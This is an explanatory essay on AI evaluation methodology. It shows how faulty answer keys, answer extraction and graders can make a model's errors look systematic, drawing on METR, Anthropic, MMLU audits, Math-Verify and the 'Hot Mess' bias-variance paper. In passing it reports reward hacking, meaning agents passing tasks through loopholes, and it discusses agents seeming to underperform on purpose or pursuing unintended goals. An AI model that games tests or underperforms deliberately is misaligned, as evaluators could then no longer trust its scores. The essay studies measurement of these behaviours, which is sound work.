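# When the scoring target differs from what the model was answering

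## Name the target before calling an error systematic

In an AI evaluation, a model responds to a prompt and a grader (a program, a person or another AI model) marks the output. Developers use the marks to compare models. Researchers also use them as evidence about what a model believes or is trying to do. For that purpose, the pattern of failures matters more than their number, because getting the same kind of question wrong every time suggests a flaw in the model. Often there is one, but sometimes the model was answering the prompt and the grader counted as correct something other than what the prompt asked for.

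METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, ran into this with its "time horizons". These measure agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a suite of mostly software work, has each agent attempt every task several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Each attempt either passes or fails (METR, 2026).

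Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that several of the tasks told the agent to optimise something to a stated score, but the grader passed only results above that score. Models that followed the instruction lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. Anthropic makes Claude, which was among the models that lost marks. Such a fault can be as small as one missing character. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and one agent stops at 80 while another continues to 83. If the grader's code has ">" where it should have ">=", the first agent fails and the second passes, on every run.

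METR (2026), announcing version 1.1 of the task suite in January, reports removing 15 tasks and updating 53. It says these tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to "reward-hack" (to pass through a loophole without doing the work), or had errors in their scoring functions. It does not single out the threshold tasks, so the claim about which models gained and which lost rests on Anthropic, an interested party that gives no figure for the effect. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% under the new version and GPT-5's by 55%, but METR also added 73 tasks, so these changes don't measure the effect of the thresholds alone. Isolating that effect would require re-scoring the runs, which means marking the stored outputs again with a corrected grader or key, without running the model again.

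### Four targets

"Claude got these tasks wrong" leaves open what the tasks were, and there are four things one might mean.

The *intended target* is what an evaluation's designers wanted to find out. METR wanted to know how long a task an agent can complete, and it designs its tasks to be "self-contained and well-specified" so that they are fair to both agents and humans. The *stated task* is what the prompt literally asks the model to do, which here was to reach the score. The *scoring target* is what an output must match or satisfy to pass, which here meant exceeding the score. The *pursued target* is the question or goal that the model's output actually addresses, which evaluators have to infer from evidence. An agent that works up to the stated score and stops there appears to have pursued the stated task.

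Claude's pursued target matched the stated task, but the scoring target differed from both. Whatever the higher-scoring models were pursuing happened to satisfy the grader. In both cases, the scores measured the intended target less accurately because they depended partly on how literally a model took its instructions, which METR was not trying to measure.

Identifying an agent's pursued target does not explain why the agent pursued it. An agent that reaches 83 when the prompt asks for 80 may have ignored the instruction, or it may have taken 80 as a minimum, as many people would. The score is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires reading the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did), and even that may not settle it. The term also does not imply that a model has goals in some deeper sense.

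A grader makes a false rejection when it fails a correct answer and a false acceptance when it passes a wrong one. METR works hard to find false acceptances. After the runs finish, it flags possible reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual reading, and several reviewers check the flagged runs before the scores are final. But a search for cheating mainly covers suspicious passes, and the errors caused by the threshold fault were among the failures.

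Human testers generally work from the same instructions as the agents, so some of them may have stopped at the stated score. The average human time wouldn't reveal the mismatch, though, because METR calculates it from successful attempts only and would have excluded anyone who stopped there and failed.

### Where a mismatch can enter

Several steps lie between the prompt and the number on a leaderboard, and a mismatch can enter at any of them.

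| Part, in order | What it does | How a mismatch enters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Sets the stated task | The wording omits something the grader checks, or asks for something else |
| Output | Gives the model's answer; for an agent, also the files or database entries it leaves behind | The output answers a different reading of the prompt from the one the designers had in mind |
| Answer extraction | Picks the final answer out of a longer output | The program picks the wrong number, or finds none |
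| Reference answer, or key | Supplies the stored answer for comparison | The key was wrong from the start, or the world has changed since someone wrote it |
| Grader | Compares the output with the key, or applies tests or a rubric | The grader demands more than the prompt asked for, or less |
| Score | Combines the marks into one figure | The software counts an attempt that nobody marked as a failure |

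Reference drift occurs when an answer key that was right when written becomes wrong or outdated. An LLM judge is a language model that does the grading. Some evaluations lack an answer key or an LLM judge. Many agent tasks, for example, have no stored answer, only a scoring function that checks the agent's work.

A grader specification is a given version of the rules, tests or rubric that a grader applies. The definition includes the version because changing it can change the result. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards and found that rescoring saved runs with a newer evaluator reordered one of them, even though the change was a correct fix that its makers had announced. In another case, a check that misread four files cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error message.

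### Why a repeated error looks like a belief

When a model answers the same question many times, its error has two parts. Systematic error, which statisticians call bias, stays the same across runs, while variance is the part that changes. Both appear in METR's results. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

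Consistent failure tempts people to theorize about the model in a way that mixed results seldom do. They reason that chance failures would come and go, so the cause must be something that persists between runs, namely the trained model. They may suppose that it picked up a false belief in training or has a goal other than the one in the prompt. An agent that always stops at 80 and always fails could seem lazy, or even seem to be underperforming on purpose.

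The first half of that reasoning is sound, but the second half leaves out the grader, which also stays the same from run to run. The same code compares every output with the same key, so a fixed fault in the code or the key adds to the systematic part of the measured error, just as a false belief would. Extra runs average out the variance but leave the investigator more confident in a figure that still contains the grader's fault.

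Liu describes a grading failure that could easily be mistaken for evidence that general-purpose agents are less accurate. On an airline customer-service benchmark, a general-purpose agent trailed a system built specially for that benchmark by 13 points on the tasks that touch its database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the grading, so the software scored only about half of its attempts and recorded the others as failures. Liu graded the missing half by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent, and the overall gap closed.

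Anthropic advises that with the strongest current models, a 0% pass rate over many trials, such as 100, usually means the task is broken, not that the agent is incapable. Such a result is a good reason to inspect the task, but it is weaker evidence that any single task is broken, and its strength depends on who built the suite. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, explains that it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, so its suite should contain many valid tasks with a 0% pass rate. The number of trials also matters. METR's standard procedure is six runs per task, and an agent with a 30% chance of success on each run would fail all six about 12% of the time.

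Flawed tasks distort results more as models improve. METR points out that if broken or unfair tasks held every model to 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon of every model would be zero. Even at lower success rates, flawed tasks account for a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose two tasks in a suite of 100 are impossible to pass. A model that solves half of the 98 sound tasks fails 49 of them, plus the two impossible ones. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about five of them, plus the same two, so nearly 30% of its failures come from the test. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

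"Bias" can also mean social bias, which is unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups of people. Social and statistical bias can each occur without the other. A grader that rejects "$4.00" because the key has "4" adds a systematic error to the score but treats no group unfairly. A model that rates job applicants might penalise one group heavily on some runs and hardly at all on others. Much of that effect would be variance, but the model would still be treating the group unequally. A test for social bias can itself be statistically biased if its key marks a defensible answer as stereotyped.

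### Whose error it is

Sometimes the model is simply wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer "Your flight has been booked", but the database may hold no reservation. If there is none, the agent has failed under any sensible reading of the task, and a better grader would fail it too.

In other cases the grader, which here includes the answer key, is wrong. The METR thresholds are an example, since the prompt was clear and the grader required something else. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab distinguish a wrong key from a marking fault, such as rejecting "$4.00", and the two need different repairs. Either can badly distort a ranking. On GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the researchers revised the benchmark and second from the top afterwards.

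Some tasks have more than one right answer. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building software from source code, found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. An agent that saved its script elsewhere had done nothing wrong, and the tests ran as written. Re-scoring alone cannot fix this, because someone first has to decide which answers should count, or else rewrite the prompt and run the models again. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes.

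The frequency of each kind of fault will vary between benchmarks. Stanford AI Lab researchers had people inspect the first 100 GSM8K questions, using responses from a public leaderboard, and about 30 were flawed. Of those, about 93% had grading faults, about 3% were ambiguous, and about 3% had wrong answer keys. The researchers describe the leaderboard's grading as severely faulty, so these proportions are weak evidence about other tests.

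A low score can also reflect several kinds of fault at once. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, the score was 95%. But the second run also used a less restrictive scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, so the 53-point gain shouldn't all be attributed to the grader.

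Some cases can still be disputed after everyone has read the transcript. In a flight-booking problem from τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to help the customer, but failed the test as written. Anthropic considers its answer better for the user, which may well be right, though an airline with that policy might disagree. Whether the model made an error depends on whether the benchmark's designers wanted to test service to the customer or adherence to the rules, and only they can say which.

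## Work out what a mismatch does to the measured bias

Suppose a question has a numerical answer. Let *y* be the correct answer (the true target) and *s* the answer in the key (the scoring target). On a given run the model answers *f*, and E[*f*] is the average of its answers over a very large number of runs. An evaluator who trusts the key works out the model's bias as E[*f*] − *s*. Adding and subtracting *y* splits that figure in two:

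measured bias = E[*f*] − *s* = (E[*f*] − *y*) + (*y* − *s*)

The first bracket is the model's own bias. The second is the mismatch, which has nothing to do with the model. The average squared error also splits:

measured error = E[(*f* − *s*)²] = (E[*f*] − *s*)² + Var(*f*)

The variance, Var(*f*), is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their mean. It doesn't depend on the key, so a wrong key changes the bias but not the variance.

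Running the model more times does not remove the error that a mismatch adds to the measured bias. Say the correct answer is 20, the answer key lists 23, and the model's answers average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The model has no bias, but its measured bias is −3. After four runs, the standard error of the average is 2, and an evaluator might attribute a gap of 3 to chance. After 100 runs, the standard error is 0.4, and the same gap looks like strong evidence that the model is biased.

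The two bracketed terms can also cancel. If the model makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, and answers 23 on average, its measured bias is zero. So a good score doesn't prove that the key is right.

A mismatch doesn't change the variance of the model's answers, but it can change the variance of its marks. Suppose a model answers A in half its runs and B in the other half, and the correct answer is A but the key lists C. The model would pass half its runs with the correct key, but it fails all of them with this one. Its answers still vary while its marks don't, so evaluators need to keep both to separate bias from variance.

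### Measuring how AI systems fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this decomposition to ask what the failures of very capable AI systems will look like. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal that its makers did not intend, which should show up as bias. Or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal at all, which should show up as variance. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both totals taken over a set of questions:

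error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

The measure runs from 0, where a model makes the same errors every time, to 1, where all of its errors are inconsistent. Because it is the share of errors that are inconsistent, it can rise even while the model makes fewer errors.

The tasks included multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety-relevant behaviour, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. On the benchmarks, they generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they collected three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

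Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy MMLU questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. They take this as some evidence that when future AI systems fail, the result may resemble an industrial accident more than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

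All of this depends on the target. Critics pointed out that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and that a rock would too. One author agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare outcomes with it. Critics also objected that a model can be biased because it lacks an ability, not because it is inclined towards the wrong outcome. The author answered that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and that a lack of ability could cause one. That seems fair as a definition, but an evaluator still has to rule out inability and a wrong answer key before inferring a misaligned goal from measured bias.

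Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model part, the average gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and a specification part, the gap between that objective and the intended one. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, but they worry that where it exists, the specification part would eventually dominate the error, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve.

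The algebra resembles the split at the start of this section, but the specification part concerns what training rewarded, whereas *y* − *s* concerns what the evaluator marks as correct. A model trained on a flawless objective could still be scored on a benchmark with many wrong answer keys. In an appendix, the paper separately assumes, "for simplicity", that there are no wrong labels.

### How good the keys are

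That assumption is false for MMLU, as one of the Hot Mess paper's authors had already helped to show. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. In their sample, which gives every subject equal weight, the figure was above 9%. Hägele and colleagues also took 100 questions per subject, so the higher figure probably describes their data better. Only some of these faults are wrong answer keys. Others are unclear wording or a second correct option. The faults are also spread very unevenly across subjects, affecting 57% of the Virology questions.

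The evidence on GPQA is thinner. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond may be invalid. Diamond is a subset that went through strict expert checks, so there is little reason to expect the rest of GPQA to be cleaner. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Those faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Hägele and colleagues scored SWE-bench by the share of tests that a model's code passes, so a test that no reasonable solution passes adds to the bias but not to the variance.

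Perhaps one benchmark question in ten is faulty. Whether that matters depends on how many real errors the model makes.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It is always right on 950 of them and split evenly between the right option and one wrong option on the other 50, so its true accuracy is 97.5%.

To use squared error here, we write each answer as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, and write the key the same way. A wrong answer then differs from the key in two places and has a squared error of 2. On a split question, the model's average answer is ½ for the right option and ½ for the wrong one. Its squared bias is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and its variance is also ½. Over the 50 split questions, squared bias and variance each total 25, so error-incoherence is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.50.

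If 40 of the questions that the model always gets right have a wrong answer key, the model's answers stay the same, but each of those questions now adds 2 to the squared bias and nothing to the variance. The total error rises from 50 to 130, error-incoherence falls to 25/130 = 0.19, and measured accuracy falls to 93.5%.

A better model might be split on only 10 questions. Its error-incoherence would also be 0.50 with correct keys, but with the same 40 wrong keys it is 5/90 = 0.06, so the better model looks more systematically wrong.

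| | Weaker model, sound keys | Weaker model, 40 wrong keys | Better model, sound keys | Better model, 40 wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split questions | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured accuracy | 97.5% | 93.5% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Squared bias | 25 | 105 | 5 | 85 |
| Variance | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence, squared error | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence, logarithmic error | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

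In the last row, the error is based on logarithms of probabilities, as in the paper's headline results. The levels are different, but the pattern is the same.

Made-up votes in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) show how sensitive the logarithmic version is to the answer key. Suppose a model answers a three-option question nine times. Error-incoherence is 1.000 if eight answers match the key and one doesn't, but 0.125 if one answer matches and the other eight all pick the same wrong option. Graham and colleagues use these cases to criticise the measure, because a model that is nearly always right gets the maximum score for incoherence. The cases also show the effect of a wrong key, since the same eight votes for A and one for B score 1.000 if the key has A and 0.125 if it has B.

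### What wrong keys could do to the paper's findings

Wrong answer keys add to the measured bias, so they make errors look more systematic than they are. With correct keys, error-incoherence in the Hot Mess paper would probably be higher, which would strengthen the paper's argument.

Wrong keys lower error-incoherence most for the best models, because those models make the fewest real errors to dilute the ones the keys create. This works against the reported rise in error-incoherence with model size on hard questions, so wrong keys can't produce that rise by themselves. But they could help produce the reported fall with size on easy questions. In the worked example, the fall from 0.19 to 0.06 comes entirely from the keys.

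The finding about reasoning length is more vulnerable to wrong answer keys than it first appears. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions. Suppose a model is split on 10 of 1,000 short-reasoning questions and 400 of 1,000 long-reasoning ones, and each group has 40 wrong keys. True error-incoherence is 0.50 in both groups, but the measured values are 0.06 and 0.42, so evenly spread wrong keys would create a false rise. If models reason longer on faulty questions, perhaps because none of the options fits, the wrong keys will be concentrated in the long group, which could flatten the slope instead.

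Hägele and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. For each GPQA question and each SWE-bench task, they divided a model's attempts into a shorter half and a longer half. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. Both halves are scored against the same key, so if their answers were distributed in the same way, any key would give both the same value. A wrong key can therefore change the size of the gap but can't create one. This within-question comparison supports the main finding better than the slopes across questions do.

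Another option is to use measures that don't depend on the answer key. Graham and colleagues computed three from the paper's raw data: how often two answers to the same question disagree, how often an answer differs from the model's most common one, and how widely the answers spread over the options. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all three were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families they examined. Wrong keys can't have affected these results. These measures differ from the paper's, though, and both sets of results can be true, because a model can change its answer less often overall while a larger share of its remaining errors comes from changed answers.

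Graham and colleagues also describe how the paper's trend could arise without wrong keys. Questions that a weak model always gets wrong add to its total error but not to its variance. A stronger model that learns to solve them loses that bias, so its error-incoherence rises. Graham and colleagues say this alone can produce the headline trend with size. A question with a wrong key has a different effect, because a model that finds the correct answer more reliably is marked wrong more reliably.

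That suggests looking for wrong keys among the questions that strong models all fail in the same way. *From Small to Large* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested twelve models on medical questions and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys. On 94 questions, all twelve models missed the keyed answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. The audit faulted the question or its key in 59 of these (63%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models merely disagreed with each other. The auditor did not see the models' answers, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the published key. Still, an AI auditor may share the misconceptions of the models it is checking, and no clinician confirmed its findings.

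A good trick question would also make models agree with each other. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspect keys by comparing how models of different strength answer each question, and flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On all six, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. GPQA's question writers designed the wrong options to attract non-experts in this way. The audit assumed GPQA's keys were correct, so it counted all six as false alarms, but a few could be real faults. Consistent disagreement with the key is a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether the key or the models are right.

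### Comparing two models

Many evaluations report only accuracy, and for those there is a simpler formula. Let *a* be the true share of correct answers. Let *m* be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and let *w* be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. Then:

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

If *m* and *w* are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *m* − *w*. For example, with *m* at 10% and *w* at 5%, a true gap of 4 points is measured as 3.4. The order stays the same as long as *m* and *w* add up to less than 100%, so a grader with the same error rates for every model will usually rank them correctly even if every score is wrong.

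A mismatch can reverse a ranking when the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 80% and another 84%, and the grader accepts no wrong answers. It rejects 2% of the first model's correct answers and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes its answers in an unusual format. The measured scores are 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% and 0.84 × 0.90 = 75.6%, so the worse model scores higher. The order flips once the grader rejects more than about 6.7% of the better model's correct answers. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) also reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved a long way up the rankings after researchers fixed such faults in a benchmark.

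Wrong keys can also produce different rates for different models, even though every model faces the same key. A model that knows the correct answer fails the question, while a weaker one may pick the key's wrong option by luck. A model may also have memorised the key. Gema and colleagues found that in Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better, and they suggest that the models had seen these questions in training. Memorising wrong keys raises a model's *w*.

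Removing the faulty questions can leave a test too short to rank models reliably. Gema and colleagues compared ten strong models on MMLU's Virology questions before and after removing the faulty ones. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 0.57, eighth of the ten, to 0.93, joint first. But if 57 of 100 questions are faulty, only 43 are left, and the ten models' new scores range from 0.86 to 0.93, a difference of three questions. The old ranking was also unreliable, because of its answer keys.

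### When the grader changes a decision

A study of exact matching illustrates the formula with real answers and shows that the harm can go beyond the score. An exact-match grader marks an answer correct only if it matches a stored reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared such a grader with human judgments on 141 short answers to factual questions. The humans judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 and accepted none of the 26.

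In the formula's terms, *a* is 82%, *m* is 42% and *w* is 0, so measured accuracy is 48%. The estimate of *w* comes from only 26 wrong answers, so the true value could be as high as about 11%. A looser grader, which looked for a reference answer anywhere in the response, cut the false rejections from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the wrong answers. Measured accuracy was then 70%, which is still 12 points too low.

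Feng and colleagues were mainly interested in a model's confidence, meaning its stated probability that its answer is correct. Developers often adjust these probabilities because models tend to be overconfident. They choose between adjustments with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the mark (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The researchers used exact matching to mark answers, both when fitting several adjustment rules and when choosing the best rule for each combination of dataset and model. They then tested the chosen rules on the 141 answers.

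Under exact matching, the chosen rules beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points, but under the human judgments they were worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). Both comparisons used the same answers and probabilities.

The reason is easy to see in a single case. A model gives a correct answer with a raw confidence of 1.00, and an adjustment rule lowers this to 0.72. With the correct mark of 1, the raw confidence has a squared error of 0 and the adjusted one has 0.08, so the raw confidence wins. If exact matching rejects the answer, the mark becomes 0, the errors become 1.00 and 0.52, and the adjusted confidence wins. More generally, for two rules with confidences *p* and *q*, Feng and colleagues show that the grader shifts the difference between their Brier scores by exactly

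−2 × the average of (*p* − *q*)(grader's mark − human mark)

An answer on which the two rules agree adds nothing to the measured bias, even if the grader marks it wrongly. Exact matching's errors were all false rejections, so each one favoured whichever rule was less confident in that answer, and the errors added up instead of cancelling.

In practice, a system using the rules chosen by exact matching would withhold answers too often. If it gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would suppress 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than it would using the raw confidence, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

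Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure with 255 new questions. The human judgments again favoured the raw confidence, but by only 0.017, and the 95% interval included zero unless they counted the model's refusals to answer as failures. The reversal is therefore well supported in the pilot, but its usual size is uncertain. The identity follows from algebra and doesn't depend on either sample.

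The point about repeated runs also applies when the grader is a language model. Averaging an LLM judge's marks for the same answer reduces the fluctuation between runs, but any error the judge makes every time remains. In one set of answers, Feng and colleagues found 26 that the reference-based labels marked wrong but that their human annotators judged correct. LLM judges given only the reference answers scored these 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. More runs, or more judges with the same incomplete list of reference answers, would not have closed that gap.

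### Scores close to 100%

Even a small false-rejection rate *m* matters when you are testing whether a model is almost perfectly reliable. If *w* is 0, measured accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *m*. With *m* at 0.5%, a model needs a true success rate of about 99.5% to reach a measured 99%.

This makes it hard to estimate an agent's 99% time horizon. METR says that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with label noise far below 1%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about three of 300 tasks, so two broken tasks would nearly double its failures. The rate of faulty questions in MMLU is at least six times too high for this.

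## Check whether the answer was read correctly

To mark an output against a key, a grader picks the final answer out of the text (answer extraction) and then decides whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. Either step can go wrong on a correct output, and the two kinds of error need different fixes.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of both an extraction failure and an equivalence failure from a public ranking that the company ran. In the extraction failure, a model finished a problem with "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting. The grader recorded no answer because it searched for the words "Final answer is" and didn't find them. In the equivalence failure, the grader had the right values to compare, 1/3 and 0.333333, but treated them as different because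 it could not round.

Extraction failures and comparison failures look the same in a table of scores. To tell them apart, you need the extracted answer as well as the output and the mark. If the extracted answer is missing, or isn't the one the model gave, extraction failed. If it is the model's answer and an expert would accept it, the comparison failed.

Evaluators should also check that the model finished its replies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The first figure is low enough to raise suspicion, but the 52% accuracy at 256 tokens looks plausible, even though the limit cut off 59% of the replies. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on, a 256-token limit left no room for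 an answer. Reports should therefore give the share of replies that hit the limit alongside the score.

### A small average gain can hide a large one

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced its old maths grader with Math-Verify, a program that recognises more answer formats and more equivalent expressions. When Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models on its leaderboard, the average model was credited with solving 61 more of 1,324 hard maths problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points.

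The gain was very uneven. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek's models nearly tripled because those models usually put their answers in boxes. The top 20 in maths changed almost completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the front. On the overall leaderboard, which combines maths with other tests, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. The old grader's false-rejection rate differed between model families, and as the previous section showed, such a difference can put a worse model ahead of a better one.

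Hugging Face found the problem because Qwen's scores were suspiciously low compared with those its developers had published. Without published scores for comparison, a model family might have continued to be considered bad at maths. The company doesn't say how many wrong answers the new grader accepts, so part of the 61-problem gain may come from wrong answers marked as correct.

Checkers can mark a correct answer wrong for many reasons besides boxes and rounding. *TinyV* (2025), a study of rule-based checkers, found that the most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, and that these varied too much for fixed rules to cover.

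### Splitting a gap between two scorers

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (May 2026) measured the two steps. It started from a gap of about 20 points between two scorers that marked the same outputs on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It then marked eight outputs per problem from each of two Qwen3 models in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line starting with "Answer:", but Qwen3 often left that line out because it had learned in training to box its answers.

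| Accuracy on identical outputs | "Answer:" line, text must match | "Answer:" line or box, text must match | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

For the smaller model on MATH-500, the score changes by 77.8 points in total. Reading boxed answers accounts for 59.6 of those points, and switching to Math-Verify accounts for the other 18.2. The original puzzle was about the switch to Math-Verify, which changes the other model's score by 22.8 points. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes the effect of the switch to the text-matching scorer rejecting answers that were equivalent to the key but written differently, such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8.

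Math-Verify also uses its own extraction method, so the comparison doesn't test equivalence alone. But results on AIME, a mathematics competition, suggest that recognizing equivalent answers explains most of the gain on MATH-500. AIME answers are whole numbers, which leave little room for equivalent forms, and Math-Verify raised AIME scores by only 1 to 3 points. If better extraction had produced the MATH-500 gain, AIME scores should have risen by a similar amount.

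The choice of scorer can also reverse the apparent effect of training. The same post re-marked Qwen3-8B after training that shortened its reasoning. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 19% to 85% by the strictest scorer but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% by Math-Verify. The trained model had started to write plain "Answer:" lines, as the prompt asked, and Math-Verify's default settings miss many of those when the answer is a word (such as "Evelyn"), a letter or a fraction in plain text. A second pass that read the "Answer:" line recovered 129 of the 4,000 outputs and raised the trained model's score to 96.2%. The untrained model would score at most 97.1% with the same second pass, so most of the apparent loss came from the grader. Math-Verify is a better grader than the ones it replaced here, but its results still need checking whenever a model's style changes.

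### Looser rules make other mistakes

A permissive grader can miss more correct answers than a strict one. Verma tested three extraction rules on a single set of Qwen3-8B outputs for the 1,319 GSM8K questions. A strict rule, which took the number after a "####" marker, found 1,159 correct answers. Taking the last number in the reply found 1,192. A loose rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, found only 720.

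The loose rule did worst because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic, so it picked up the wrong number from replies that contained the right one. The same fault can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. Suppose the key is 18 and a model writes that 18 eggs are left, then doubles the number by mistake and answers 36. A rule that picks up the 18 would mark the reply correct. The last-number rule would make the same mistake if a reply ended "The answer is 20, not 18." Verma does not claim that any of the three rules is the correct one, and the highest count isn't necessarily the most accurate.

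Looser comparison can also test for something other than what the question asked. On MATH-500, Math-Verify accepted some answers that stricter comparison had rejected, including x² − 2x + 1 where the key had (x − 1)². The two are equal, but if a question asks the model to factorise x² − 2x + 1, a checker that tests only for equality will give full marks to a model that copies the expression from the question.

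Using an LLM judge involves a similar trade-off. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared one with a rule-based method on 400 outputs that people had marked. The LLM recognized more of the correct answers but accepted wrong answers slightly more often.

One way to look for this damage is to read a sample of the answers whose marks changed in each direction, which is much less work than checking the whole test again. If the new rule marks the same outputs as the old one, any new false acceptance must be among the answers whose marks changed from wrong to right, and any new false rejection among those whose marks changed from right to wrong.

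### A wording fault that looked like bad reasoning

Equivalence failures also occur outside maths, and they can be mistaken for a specific weakness in a model. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested AI models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Each model answered each question twice, once unaided and once with the relevant rule in the prompt. Epstein counted it as a recall failure if the model was wrong unaided but right with the rule, and as a reasoning failure if it was wrong both times, because the model had been given the rule and apparently could not apply it.

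Models filled in a form with named fields, so extracting their answers was easy. But the grader required an exact match, and when Epstein read the answers labelled as reasoning failures, many were correct but worded or punctuated differently from the key. Models had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or typed "2–6" with a longer dash than the key's. Supplying the rule doesn't help a model match the key's punctuation, so the grader rejected these answers with and without the rule, and the scheme counted them as failures of reasoning.

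Epstein added a fixed list of options to the affected questions and reran every model on them. After he converted the main batch of nine, reasoning failures on those questions fell from 107 to 16, which brought the benchmark total from 168 to 77.

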